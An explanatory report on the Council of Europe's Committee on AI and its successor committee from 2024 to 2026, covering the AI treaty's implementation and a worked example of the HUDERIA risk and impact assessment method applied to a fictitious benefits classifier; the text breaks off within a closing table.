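# The Council of Europe's Committee on AI after its treaty was adopted, 2024 to 2026

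## The Committee, the treaty and the work left after May 2024

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) was an intergovernmental committee of the Council of Europe from 2022 to the end of 2025. It negotiated the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. A treaty does not bind states until they ratify it, and this one requires governments to manage the risks of AI without laying down a procedure for doing so. The CAI spent most of its remaining year and a half working on one. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which covers a broader field, succeeded it on 1 January 2026.

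Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949. It is based in Strasbourg and is separate from the European Union. It now has 46 members, made up of all 27 EU countries and 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly in its member states. It works through treaties, which states may choose whether to ratify, and through non-binding recommendations. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies, takes the organisation's decisions, and a Parliamentary Assembly of delegates from national parliaments advises it.

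### Who sat in the CAI

Each of the 46 governments sent representatives to the CAI. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page lists fourteen observer states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Ghana, Cameroon, Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. The European Union, UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also took part. Companies took part through a partnership with digital businesses, which they joined by exchanging letters with the Council of Europe. Civil society groups and research institutions could ask the Committee for observer status. Under the terms of reference in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, partner internet companies and civil society organisations could attend meetings but not vote.

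Three of the fourteen observer states joined after negotiations on the treaty had ended, but in time for some of the work on how to apply it. The Committee of Ministers admitted Cameroon in November 2024 and Ghana in April 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) on the May plenary. Ecuador followed in September 2025.

### What the treaty asks of its Parties

A Party to the Framework Convention must ensure that activities throughout the life cycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty sets out principles including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and Parties must give people a way to seek a remedy when an AI system violates their rights. These duties apply to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A Party must also address the risks from other private companies,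 either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking other suitable measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The duty that shaped the CAI's later work is in Article 16, which requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, in proportion to the severity and probability of harm. Those measures must take account of the people whose rights are at stake, and must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each Party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

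### The three tasks after adoption

Guidance on risk assessment was the only task the CAI could finish by itself. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the September plenary describes a three-level plan that the Committee had agreed at its third plenary in January 2023. The top level is the general duty in Article 16, the second is a stand-alone, non-binding methodology, and the third is a practical model for applying the methodology. The methodology and the model share the name HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment. Under its terms of reference, the CAI had until the end of 2024 to complete the methodology.

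Ratification was up to governments and, for the EU, its own institutions. The CAI could not make them ratify faster, but it could promote the treaty and ask delegations about their progress, and its Secretariat (the Council of Europe staff who served it) could offer help.

The remaining task was to provide a body to oversee the treaty. The treaty gives this role to a Conference of the Parties, which cannot exist until there are Parties. Another body had to look after the treaty in the meantime, and in May 2024 the only candidate was the Committee on AI, whose mandate would expire at the end of 2025. Officials were already considering how the tasks were connected that September, when Gianluca Esposito, the Council of Europe's Director General of Human Rights and Rule of Law, spoke to the delegations about how HUDERIA fitted into the Conference's future work.

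### The calendar

The CAI met four more times in plenary after the treaty's adoption, and the CDNET's calendar has two plenaries in 2026.

| Plenary | Dates | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, 11th | 17–19 September 2024 | Election of a new chair; discussion of the first draft of the HUDERIA Methodology |
| CAI, 12th | 26–28 November 2024 | Adoption of the Methodology; exchange on the Committee's future |
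| CAI, 13th | 14–15 May 2025 | Work on the HUDERIA Model; news on signatures and ratifications |
| CAI, 14th | 3–5 November 2025 | Adoption of the first part of the Model; opinion on AI and migration; handover |
| CDNET, 1st | 15–17 April 2026 | Elections; scope of the work; admission of observers |
| CDNET, 2nd | 21–23 October 2026 | Planned adoption of guidance on roles and responsibilities in AI projects |

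By September 2024 the terms had expired for the chair, the vice-chair and the seven other members of the Bureau, which steers the Committee's work between plenaries. Ambassador Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, who had chaired the negotiation, handed the chair to Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain and stayed on as vice-chair.

Two months later the delegations discussed what should happen to the Committee after 2025. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the November plenary mentions a proposal for a steering committee on new and emerging technologies, already abbreviated CDNET. The delegations did not formally endorse the proposal, and only the Committee of Ministers could create the new committee. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024), they stressed more generally that the intergovernmental and multistakeholder work on standards and policy needed to continue,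 and instructed the Secretariat to bring the outcome to the Secretary General's notice. The word "multistakeholder" mattered because it meant keeping companies and civil society involved.

In May 2025 the delegations were worried about time. They had planned two days for their last meeting but asked the Secretariat to look for a third so that they could get further with the HUDERIA Model, and they got the extra day.

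At that last meeting, the CAI also considered a Parliamentary Assembly recommendation on AI and migration, on which the Committee of Ministers had asked for its opinion. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) on the November plenary notes that this was the first such request about an Assembly text. The Secretariat had limited its draft comments to the CAI's field because other bodies, including the Steering Committee for Human Rights, were to comment on theirs. The delegations amended and adopted the draft. The task was modest, but the CAI's successor, the CDNET, has continued the advisory role. In June 2026 it commented on a text about helping local authorities to use AI, written by the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, another Council of Europe body. The Council of Europe's *Comments on Congress of Local and Regional Authorities Recommendation 546 (2026)* (2026) welcome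 that text and point to its many references to the Framework Convention.

### From the CAI to the CDNET

The CAI closed its last plenary on 5 November 2025, before its successor existed. The Secretariat could say only that the successor might first meet in April 2026, if the Committee of Ministers agreed to create it. The ministers' deputies agreed on 18 November, at their budget meeting, and the CAI's mandate ended on 31 December as planned.

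The CDNET therefore existed for more than three months without a chair or a meeting. The Council of Europe's legal directorate had told delegations in November that the Secretariat and the CAI's Bureau could keep working together until the new committee was in place. The former Bureau met in Strasbourg on 10 March 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* page, and helped prepare all the working documents for the April plenary.

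At the November plenary, the Secretariat announced that the Council of Europe's internal oversight office was starting an evaluation of the whole organisation's work on AI, partly to advise on where that work should go next. The deputies fixed the CDNET's tasks for 2026 and 2027 about two weeks later, well before the evaluators could have had much to report.

On paper, those tasks are much wider than the CAI's, which were to finish a treaty and write a risk methodology. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital* (2025) put the CDNET in charge of conducting and coordinating all intergovernmental work on new and emerging technologies. It can propose common policies to the member states, including new standards, and is to follow the work on data protection and help other committees when AI comes up in their fields. It also continues HUDERIA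 and acts as custodian of the Framework Convention until the Conference of the Parties exists.

The list of deliverables is a good deal narrower. It has eleven items with deadlines up to the end of 2027, and seven of them continue HUDERIA in some form. The others are:

- a study of trends in the use of AI that raise human rights issues
- a survey of what other Council of Europe committees are doing on AI and new technologies
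- a report on the organisation's strategic vision
- participation in international forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance

None of the eleven is a new treaty or a recommendation to member states. All have priority 1, so the ranking doesn't help decide what to drop if time runs short. It may well run short, since the Committee has two three-day plenaries a year.

The committee held its first plenary on 16 and 17 April 2026, after a thematic conference on 15 April (Council of Europe, *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg*, 2026). Members discussed whether to deal with AI alone or with other technologies too, which the committee has yet to decide, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026). Quantum technologies, neurotechnology, AI companions and robotics all came up as areas of interest.

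Members elected Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, the posts they had held in the CAI. Two of the seven other Bureau members, Işıl Selen Denemeç of Türkiye and Amit Thapar of the United Kingdom, had served on the old Bureau, and the other five were new. Thapar's term is one year.

### Members and observers of the CDNET

Each of the 46 member states has one vote. A state outside the Council of Europe that is party to one of its conventions may also vote in meetings that deal with that convention, if the convention has no body of its own that includes all the Parties.

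The number of states taking part without a vote has grown again. All fourteen of the CAI's observer states kept a place, and the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* page also lists Brazil and Cabo Verde, along with Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia, which have neighbourhood partnerships with the organisation. Egypt and the Republic of Korea had also applied by April but are not listed.

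Civil society organisations had to reapply because observer status in the CAI did not carry over automatically. The former Bureau agreed on a written procedure for the old observers, and 24 of them were readmitted through it. New applicants had to present themselves at a hearing during the April plenary. The committee ended up with 34 observer organisations, which implies about ten newcomers. "Civil society" is a loose label for this group, which includes digital rights organisations such as Homo Digitalis and AlgorithmWatch CH, but also the International Chamber of Commerce, the European Trade Union Confederation and the standards bodies ISO and IEC.

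On 16 April Türkiye objected to one application, from the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH). INACH, which has its office in Amsterdam and 36 member organisations in 26 countries, uses AI tools to monitor hate speech online. The meeting report gives no reason for the objection. The committee at first accepted it unanimously and closed the item, but reopened the item the next day after the Netherlands moved to reconsider. Members then failed to agree on whether to refer the question to the Committee of Ministers, and left that decision to a written vote.

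The rules favour the objector. In a letter to members in late April, the Secretariat of the Council of Europe (2026) explained that when a committee is not unanimous about an observer, the matter may go to the Committee of Ministers if two-thirds of the committee's members request it. If that means two-thirds of all 46 states, as the wording suggests, INACH's supporters needed 31 of them, and any state that failed to reply by the 8 June deadline in effect helped Türkiye. A successful vote would only have moved the decision on admitting INACH to the Committee of Ministers, where Türkiye also has a seat.

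The result of the vote is unclear. On 11 June, three days after the deadline, the Council of Europe's *Civil Society* list still had the same 34 organisations and did not include INACH, but it was too soon to conclude much from that.

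## How to assess an AI system with HUDERIA

HUDERIA is a procedure for working out what harm an AI system could do to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and what to do about it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the Methodology with the finished part of the Model, the COBRA Resources, which are checklists for the opening steps. Public authorities and companies can both use them.

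The procedure has four elements: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. The team then reviews its work for as long as the system is in use. Starting with COBRA makes sense, but users may change the order or use only the parts they need.

A fictitious case shows how the steps work. A national agency pays benefits to 1.2 million people and wants a classifier, a program that sorts claims into those to pay at once and those to flag for possible mistakes or fraud. A caseworker checks each flagged claim and can stop the payment.

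### Context-based risk analysis

COBRA begins with preliminary scoping, in which the team records the system's purpose, where it will operate, what data it uses, how far humans intervene and whether anyone has already checked it for bias. The team also works out who is responsible for what and lists the people the system may affect, who in the agency's case would include claimants, their children and the caseworkers. Much of this is desk research, but where appropriate the team should include both technical specialists and people who know about human rights or data protection.

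Next comes the analysis of risk factors, which are features of a system or its setting that go along with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The COBRA Resources have three lists of questions for this step:

- Resources A has ten questions on the application context, such as the sector, the number of people affected and any history of discrimination.
- Resources B has sixteen on design and development, including data quality, security and testing.
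- Resources C has eight on deployment, including staff training and human oversight.

One question in Resources A is "Is the AI system likely to be accessed by or impact upon children?" The agency pays families, so the answer is yes. For the number of people affected, the list gives examples instead of thresholds. Its example of a "large" system is a health insurer's tool affecting about 1.2 million policy holders, and its "very large" example affects over 50 million people. The team must also consider whether its training data come from a field with a record of unfair treatment. If caseworkers used to investigate foreign-born claimants more often than others, a classifier trained on their files may learn to do the same.

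Resources B begins with whether something other than an AI system could meet the same need, and how the benefits and risks would compare. The agency might instead check claims at random, or rewrite a form that people keep filling in wrongly. A later question is about measures of performance other than accuracy, which matter here because most claims are correct. If 1% contain a mistake, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate but finds none of the mistakes.

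The question on automation in Resources C comes with a warning about an "illusory" sense of human oversight. A caseworker with a long queue may confirm every flag, so that the classifier determines the outcome even if the decision is officially the caseworker's.

The third step is to map the possible impacts. Resources F lists 35 domains in six sectors and matches each to some of the 17 areas of concern in Resources E. Public benefits come under "family life and social care", for which Resources F gives seven areas: physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, freedom of thought and religion, property, health and social security, and children. The team then looks up typical risks and the relevant treaty articles in Resources E. The entry on social security covers almost exactly what the agency plans to do, and warns that mistakes in deciding eligibility or detecting overpayments can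 have severe consequences and often affect people who are already vulnerable.

Resources F leaves out the "justice" area for benefits, although Resources E describes that area as covering decisions by public administrations that people can later challenge in court. A team that relied on Resources F alone could miss a claimant's right to appeal. Both lists are only illustrative, so the team can and should add the area.

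For each impact, the team describes whom it would affect and makes a first estimate of its severity and probability. It records benefits as well as harms, partly because a system can help some groups less than others.

COBRA ends with triage, which has two purposes: to spare low-risk systems the rest of the procedure, and to decide whether to go ahead with the system at all. The team can stop if the impacts are insignificant or unlikely. It can also stop because the system is incompatible with human rights, in which case nobody should build or deploy it. To weigh benefits against risks, the team works through six "zero questions", which in short are:

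- Is AI suitable for this problem, or would existing methods do better, given the risks?
- How far will the system meet the deployer's needs?
- Will its effects be fair across the groups it touches?
- Are the data good and representative enough?
- Are there enough staff and resources to run it and reduce the risks?
- Could someone misuse it, or use it for something else?

There is no pass mark, but if a trial showed that the classifier found barely more mistakes than random checks, the answer to the opening question would count heavily against it. The rest of this example assumes that the classifier did much better and that the agency wants to proceed.

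### Stakeholder engagement

Talking to the people affected is optional in HUDERIA, and how much a team does should depend on the risks identified in COBRA. The process has five steps. The team first analyses who has a stake in the system, paying particular attention to people who face the most risk or have the least influence over it. It then considers how its members' backgrounds might limit what they notice. If nobody on the agency's team has lived on benefits, they may not realise how quickly a missed payment leads to rent arrears.

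The remaining steps are to set objectives, choose a method and carry out the engagement. The method has to suit the people concerned. An online survey would miss claimants without internet access, so the agency might hold interviews at its local offices or work through a claimants' organisation.

The agency may want to use a language model to summarise thousands of replies. *No walkovers*, a commentary on AI-assisted human rights assessments from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, warns against relying on such summaries. It argues that they cannot fully represent the views of the people affected, and that an assessment loses credibility if it drops the views of vulnerable groups because they look statistically insignificant. For example, a summary could omit wrongly stopped benefits because few respondents would mention them.

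### Risk and impact assessment

This element is mainly for systems marked as a significant risk during triage. The team first works out how each harm could come about, looking for any harms not identified in COBRA, and then assesses each harm on four variables. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope is how many people it affects and how long the effects last. Reversibility is how fully people can be restored to their earlier situation, and probability is how likely the harm is to occur. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity.

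Scope also involves "exposure", the share of a group that suffers the harm. Suppose the agency would wrongly stop payments to 1,200 people, one claimant in a thousand, and half of those people belong to a minority of 6,000 claimants. One in ten of that minority would lose money, compared with about one in 2,000 of everyone else, a difference that the total does not show.

HUDERIA has no formula for combining the variables. The authorities or, where applicable, the project team choose whether to use numbers, a matrix or verbal rules, and their choice can change the result. In the table, the agency scores two harms from 1 to 4, where 4 is worst. The scores and ranking rules are invented for this example.

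| Harm | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversal | Probability | Mean severity × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits wrongly stopped for a few | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Short delays for everyone | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

If the agency averages the three severity scores and multiplies the result by probability, delays rank first, by 8 to 6. If it ranks by scale and uses the other variables only to break ties, the wrongful stops rank first, by 4 to 1. Both rules are easy to defend, because averaging uses everything the team has measured, while ranking by scale keeps many small inconveniences from outweighing a family's loss of income.

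The averaging rule is also sensitive to small changes in scores. Raising the probability of wrongful stops from 2 to 3 lifts their total to 9 and ranks them above delays, yet a team would struggle to show that 2 is the correct score rather than 3.

The Methodology addresses this kind of conflict. For human rights, a method of combining the variables may account for both grave harms to a few people and minor harms to many, but the Methodology doesn't specify which should take priority.

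### Mitigation plan and review

The order in which the agency addresses harms matters when it cannot deal with them all at once. If it tackles delays first, it might set caseworkers a target for clearing flagged claims quickly, and hurried caseworkers would probably stop more payments by mistake. The Methodology recommends mapping how the harms depend on one another before choosing measures, which should reveal problems like this one.

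For the measures themselves, HUDERIA has a "mitigation hierarchy", from most to least preferred:

1. **Avoid.** The agency keeps paying while a caseworker checks a flagged claim. This removes the delays and postpones any wrongful stop until someone has looked at the file.
2. **Mitigate.** A second caseworker must agree before a payment stops, and the agency compares error rates between groups.
3. **Restore.** Anyone who wrongly lost benefits gets the missing money and a corrected record.
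4. **Compensate.** The agency pays for damage that it cannot undo, such as the cost of an eviction.

Avoidance costs money here because the agency will pay some claims that it later has to recover. But avoidance addresses much of both harms, so the ranking matters less if the agency can afford it.

The finished plan sets out the measures, who is responsible for them and how the agency will monitor the results. Where appropriate, it also explains how people can seek a remedy. This explanation has to give claimants enough information to challenge a decision, because they can hardly contest a classifier's flag if they don't know about it. At this point the team can also return to the zero questions with better information than it had at triage.

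Review continues until the system is retired. HUDERIA sets no timetable or fixed triggers, but it gives examples of changes that may call for another assessment, including new data, a redesigned model, a security problem or a change in the law. If parliament raised the income limit for a benefit, a classifier trained on old claims could start flagging people who had become eligible. Ideally, the agency would reassess the classifier before the new limit took effect.

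### Legal status

HUDERIA is voluntary. It has no legal effect and is not an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention. The Committee of Ministers approved the Methodology in February 2025 and the COBRA Resources a year later, but the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page still describes both as standalone, non-binding guidance. A Party may use all of HUDERIA, part of it or another method, as long as the Party meets the treaty's requirements on risk management.

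The preface to the Model also states that the Model's material sets no minimum standards and does not represent best practice. It adds that although HUDERIA is there to help, it is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". That phrase does not appear in the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the version that the CAI adopted in November 2024.

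The Council of Europe has elsewhere described a closer relationship between the Methodology and the treaty. *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*, its news item from June 2025, describes the Methodology as a tool that "supports the implementation" of the treaty and exists to put the treaty's principles into practice. According to the more carefully worded back cover of the 2026 volume, HUDERIA can support Parties in developing approaches "aligned with" the treaty.

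These statements are compatible if "supports" means only "helps with". A government can use HUDERIA to design its own rules, but it cannot use a completed HUDERIA file to prove that it has met its obligations. Ignoring HUDERIA does not breach the treaty. Legal commentary has accepted the disclaimers. *Council of Europe Publishes Aid for AI Impact Assessments* (Wahl, 2025) describes the Methodology as non-binding and complementary to other frameworks. The June 2025 item, read alone, could easily give a stronger impression.

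### Does HUDERIA leave too much to the assessor?

The main objection to HUDERIA is that an assessor with this much discretion can reach any result. The benefits case partly supports this objection. The agency could rank either harm first using the same scores, and the Methodology does not require it to choose a ranking rule before seeing the result.

Triage is a bigger worry than ranking because a finding at triage that the impacts are "insignificant" ends the assessment, while ranking only changes the order in which a team deals with harms it has already listed. The people who make that finding may also want the system built, and HUDERIA does not require anyone outside the project to confirm the finding.

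HUDERIA still puts some limits on the result. A team that follows the lists has to consider children, appeals and biased data, and has to record its answers. A reader of the agency's file could see that the agency gave wrongful stops the top score for scale and then dealt with delays first. This check works only if outsiders can see the file. HUDERIA lists publishing the findings among its criteria for stakeholder engagement, but both the criteria and the engagement are optional.

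One argument for flexibility is that legal systems differ. The treaty is open to countries outside Europe, and the same wrongly stopped benefit may fall under the European Social Charter in one country and the Protocol of San Salvador, an inter-American treaty, in another. Remedies also differ. Another argument is practical. According to Digital Watch's *Risk & impact assessment of AI on human rights & democracy* (2024), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the US State Department stressed at a panel in December 2024 that risk management has to fit the context in which people use a system. A fixed formula that suits a benefits agency might not suit a hospital or a court.

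These are good reasons to let countries and sectors choose different methods, but much weaker reasons to let each project team choose its own. HUDERIA permits both, and it also allows domestic law or policy to define the variables more precisely. A government could therefore answer much of the objection by setting a ranking rule and a triage threshold before any project begins.

There is little published evidence on how HUDERIA works in practice. The most detailed account, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026), describes a trial of COBRA on a tool from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. A group of seven, including a Council of Europe official who works on AI, first discussed the ethical risks freely. They then used ChatGPT to draft answers to the COBRA questions, and reviewed the draft both in small groups and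 as a full group. They settled on four areas of concern: physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality and children.

The structure helped the group organise its analysis and notice points missed in the earlier discussions. The drafted answers were less successful because some were too general and others contained errors. They were also harder to review because nobody in the group had written them or could explain them. Beuthan and colleagues concluded that a balanced assessment needed much more human work.

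Other research gives reason to be careful with such drafts. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading language models on scenarios about the right to water, which human rights lawyers and practitioners had checked. The models scored around 50 to 57% overall and, on the closed-form questions, did worst at spotting when someone had violated an obligation. The test covered only one right and did not use HUDERIA. But much of COBRA's mapping step involves spotting possible violations, so a team that relied on a model to save time would be using it for a task it does poorly.

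In the Seoul pilot, one group assessed one system, so the results cannot settle the argument about discretion. A proper test would have several teams assess the same system separately, then compare their triage decisions and rankings.

Some critics doubt that voluntary assessments have much effect. *The Bleak Future of Human Rights Impact Assessments in the Technology Sector*, by CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, argues that social and peer pressure has failed to make technology companies adopt human rights commitments. If that is right, a stricter formula would change little for companies, because they could decline to use it. Assessments are more promising for public agencies, which a government can order to carry them out.

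### Comparison with the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they put a high-risk system into use. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that the duty covers public bodies, private operators that provide public services, and all deployers of certain kinds of system. If the benefits agency were in the EU and its classifier counted as high-risk, the agency would have to do the assessment once the duty applied.

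HUDERIA and the EU assessment overlap a good deal in content, and both cover many rights at once. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) contrasts the EU assessment with older methods, such as data protection or gender impact assessments, which looked at one right or a small group of rights. HUDERIA is broader than the EU assessment in that it can apply to any AI system, is meant for developers as well as deployers, and starts early enough to ask whether anyone should build the system. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that Article 27 does not reach every cloud contract or partnership between AI companies, and warns against treating an assessment as a one-off compliance document. HUDERIA's iterative review is meant to prevent such one-off use, but organisations can choose whether to do it.

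An agency that is required to carry out an assessment still needs a method for doing it. Tamborini and co-authors (2025), who propose a structured method for complying with the Act, list the lack of universally accepted frameworks and standards among the main difficulties. Compatibility with the EU assessment is one of HUDERIA's stated aims, so the agency could reuse much of its COBRA work, but it would still need its own rule for ranking 1,200 people without an income against 1.2 million late payments.

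## How the guidance was drafted, taught and tested

Leslie and Klymchuk write in *From Treaty to Practice* that researchers from the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and Queen Mary University of London began developing HUDERIA with the Council of Europe in 2020. Pak, one of the CAI's legal advisers, explains in *Introducing the HUDERIA*, a slide presentation from mid-2024, that the drafters wanted to join up tasks that existing tools treated separately and keep the paperwork in proportion to the risk. Some of the freedom that HUDERIA gives its users was also deliberate. According to Pak, the drafters preferred to prescribe steps and leave the policy choices to national authorities, who know their own countries best.

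### Drafting the Methodology

The CAI examined a first draft in January 2023, at the meeting where it agreed on three levels: treaty duty, methodology and model. In September 2024, about three months before the Methodology was due, the delegations decided to separate it from the Model. The Council of Europe's report on the Bureau's November meeting in Paris describes a proposal to adopt the Methodology that month and leave the Model for 2025. The CAI adopted the Methodology on 28 November.

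This got the Methodology finished on time, but it put off most of the practical help. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025) lists what the Model was to contain, including sample questionnaires, a review of potentially problematic uses of AI and detailed guidance on method. (The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 EU governments meet, is a different body from the Council of Europe.)

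The order of the steps also changed during drafting. In Pak's outline, the full assessment of severity came in the last phase, together with the mitigation plan. The adopted Methodology places it earlier, in the risk and impact assessment, so a team knows how serious each harm is before choosing remedies.

### The COBRA Resources

In May 2025 the delegations worked through Resources E, the catalogue of areas of concern, and gave their first reactions to the question lists in Resources A, B and C. The EU's delegation made the most specific criticisms on record. It wanted the lists to cover only risk assessment, not mitigation or other stages of governance, and asked for clearer, more streamlined questions that non-experts could use.

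These requests are hard to combine. A list limited to risk assessment can alert a small agency to biased data without telling it what to do about them, and non-experts are the people most likely to need that advice. Still, there was little dispute. The same delegation praised the work, and the Council of Europe's report on the meeting records no opposing argument.

The CAI agreed to hold an online workshop on simplifying the lists, with the Turing Institute's help. Fourteen states, the EU and three organisations, including the standards body ISO, expressed interest in joining. After a working group meeting on 2 September and a round of written comments, the delegations adopted Resources A, B, C, E and F at their last plenary, which ended on 5 November. The European Commission, which had negotiated for the EU, told the member governments that the text took the EU's comments into account satisfactorily.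 The adopted lists still cover staff training and human oversight, which are ways to reduce risk as well as signs of it, so the boundary the EU wanted is not sharp.

There is no Resources D. The drafters presumably planned or wrote one, but the reports on the two 2025 plenaries don't explain why it is missing.

The rest of the Model is missing too. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*, a press report on the Methodology's adoption, had said the Model was expected in 2025. By the end of that year the CAI had finished "the first part" of it, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting*.

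### Whether the ministers approved it

The text of the decision of 25 February 2026, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of the COBRA Resources, which means acknowledging them without committing to their content. The Council of Europe has nevertheless described both the Methodology and the Resources as "approved" by its Committee of Ministers, which is too strong, at least for the Resources. The word "approved" appears in a news item that the Council of Europe published on the same day under the same main title.

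The ministers probably treated the Methodology the same way in February 2025. The CAI asked them to take note of it when submitting it, and made the same request for the Resources a year later.

This has little legal effect, since HUDERIA is voluntary either way. But a company that advertised its assessment method as approved by 46 governments would overstate its backing. EU governments went further than the Council of Europe's own ministers in December 2024, when they authorised the Commission to endorse the Methodology's adoption on the EU's behalf. Officials scheduled the same step for the Resources for 20 January 2026.

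### Trials on real systems

The first trial took place before the Methodology was finished. According to Pak, the Secretariat sent the CAI's members a proposal for the trial in June 2023. Seven states volunteered, and five of them submitted a specific use of AI for a test run in June and early July 2024. Pak doesn't name the states or the uses and gives no results, so it is unclear what, if anything, the drafters changed because of the trial.

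More is known about a pilot in Ukraine, which Leslie and Klymchuk describe. The Ministry of Digital Transformation launched it with a national webinar in September 2024, two months before the CAI adopted the Methodology, so the early work must have relied on a draft. Each company had a mentor with a legal focus who helped it through the steps. The products included:

- a video analytics platform
- assistive technologies for people managing autism or recovering from trauma
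- a career-planning service
- a fitness app that uses computer vision
- a tool that fills in doctors' reports
- a platform for analysing open-source intelligence

The companies asked for basic training in human rights, and the organisers added a presentation on it. They also wanted a tool or guidance for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples of how severe a risk is for different groups. The request about severity deserves the most attention because the ranking of harms depends on severity scores, and even companies with a mentor wanted more help setting them.

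Leslie and Klymchuk call the feedback "strikingly constructive" and conclude that such assessments lead to better products. They do not describe any product that changed or any risk that a company discovered, or say how many companies completed the process. Neither is disinterested, because Leslie helped to develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government. The Seoul group gave outsiders much more to learn from by publishing the errors in its own assessment of a diabetes tool.

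The ministry kept using the method. In August 2025 it added HUDERIA to the expertise offered in its AI sandbox, a programme in which start-ups develop products with help from the authorities. At the CAI's last plenary, Italy's delegation asked what public authorities gain from the sandbox. Ukraine's delegation replied that regulators learn what problems companies run into and can use this knowledge to make policy. Experts from the health and education ministries, among others, take part directly.

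The Council of Europe now leads a project on the sandbox with ministries in Ukraine and Moldova. Its *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* page presents the sandbox as the first large-scale national application of HUDERIA. "Large-scale" is an overstatement if judged by the six kinds of product in the pilot.

### Training

The HUDERIA Academy, a three-day course in Strasbourg in June 2025, drew about 90 people from justice ministries, ombudsperson institutions, data protection authorities, security services and parliaments. Participants practised on examples. The only published results are the attendance figure and a statement in the Council of Europe's November report that initial feedback was positive. According to the same report, several delegations were discovering the Methodology at the course, more than six months after its adoption, which suggests that the course met a need.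 To judge whether it worked, the organisers would need to know how many participants later assessed a system, and how well.

Even less is public about a workshop on cybercrime in Bucharest that September. Participants worked through a scenario and looked for risks in data collection, the model's behaviour and dealings with stakeholders. Morgan Briggs of the Turing Institute told the CAI that such practice helped people become familiar with the method. The CAI's meeting report contains no attendance figure or assessment of what participants learned.

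Later courses have been more specialised. In April 2026 the Secretariat was preparing a Health Academy with the OECD and the Council of Europe's committee on biomedicine and health, but the plenary report gives no date or programme. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities* page lists an Academy for local authorities scheduled for 17–19 November 2026. It was to test the method on a high-priority local use of AI and draw lessons for adapting it.

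### Consulting companies

The Secretariat set up the HUDERIA Platform to hear from people who build and deploy AI systems, especially small and medium-sized developers. The first meeting was on 19 and 20 June 2025, right after the Academy, and the Council of Europe planned it for 20 to 25 technical experts. The Secretariat intended to use the discussions to revise Resources A, B and C, but it has not published the experts' criticisms, so outsiders cannot trace their influence on the final lists.

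A second Platform followed on 12 and 13 February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* lists topics including documentation, grievance mechanisms and a study of what the private sector needs, but reports no conclusions. The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not identify the speaker. The organisers could therefore have published an unattributed summary of the criticisms.

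RegHorizon, a consultancy that employs one of the participants, has published a short account of an expert meeting on HUDERIA in Strasbourg. *The Council of Europe Expert Group* lists simpler tools, a vocabulary shared across sectors, and better coordination and training as priorities. It mistakenly expands COBRA as "Context-Based Research Assessment" instead of "Context-Based Risk Analysis".

Others had raised the problem of simplicity before. At a European internet governance forum in May 2025, Jordi Ascensi Sala, Andorra's head of delegation and later a trainer at the Academy, argued that small companies and municipalities need training tools and shared knowledge libraries. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and Guidance* (2025) also records discussion of visual guides to the method for such users.

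### The unfinished parts

The CDNET took over five further components of the Model and the idea of an online tool. The table combines the Council of Europe's report on the April 2026 plenary with the calendar in its *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

| Part | State in April 2026 | Next step planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stakeholder engagement | Full draft, which the CAI had already examined | Revision after comments due by 29 May, then a written procedure |
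| 2. Roles and responsibilities | Discussion paper | Draft by written procedure, for adoption in October |
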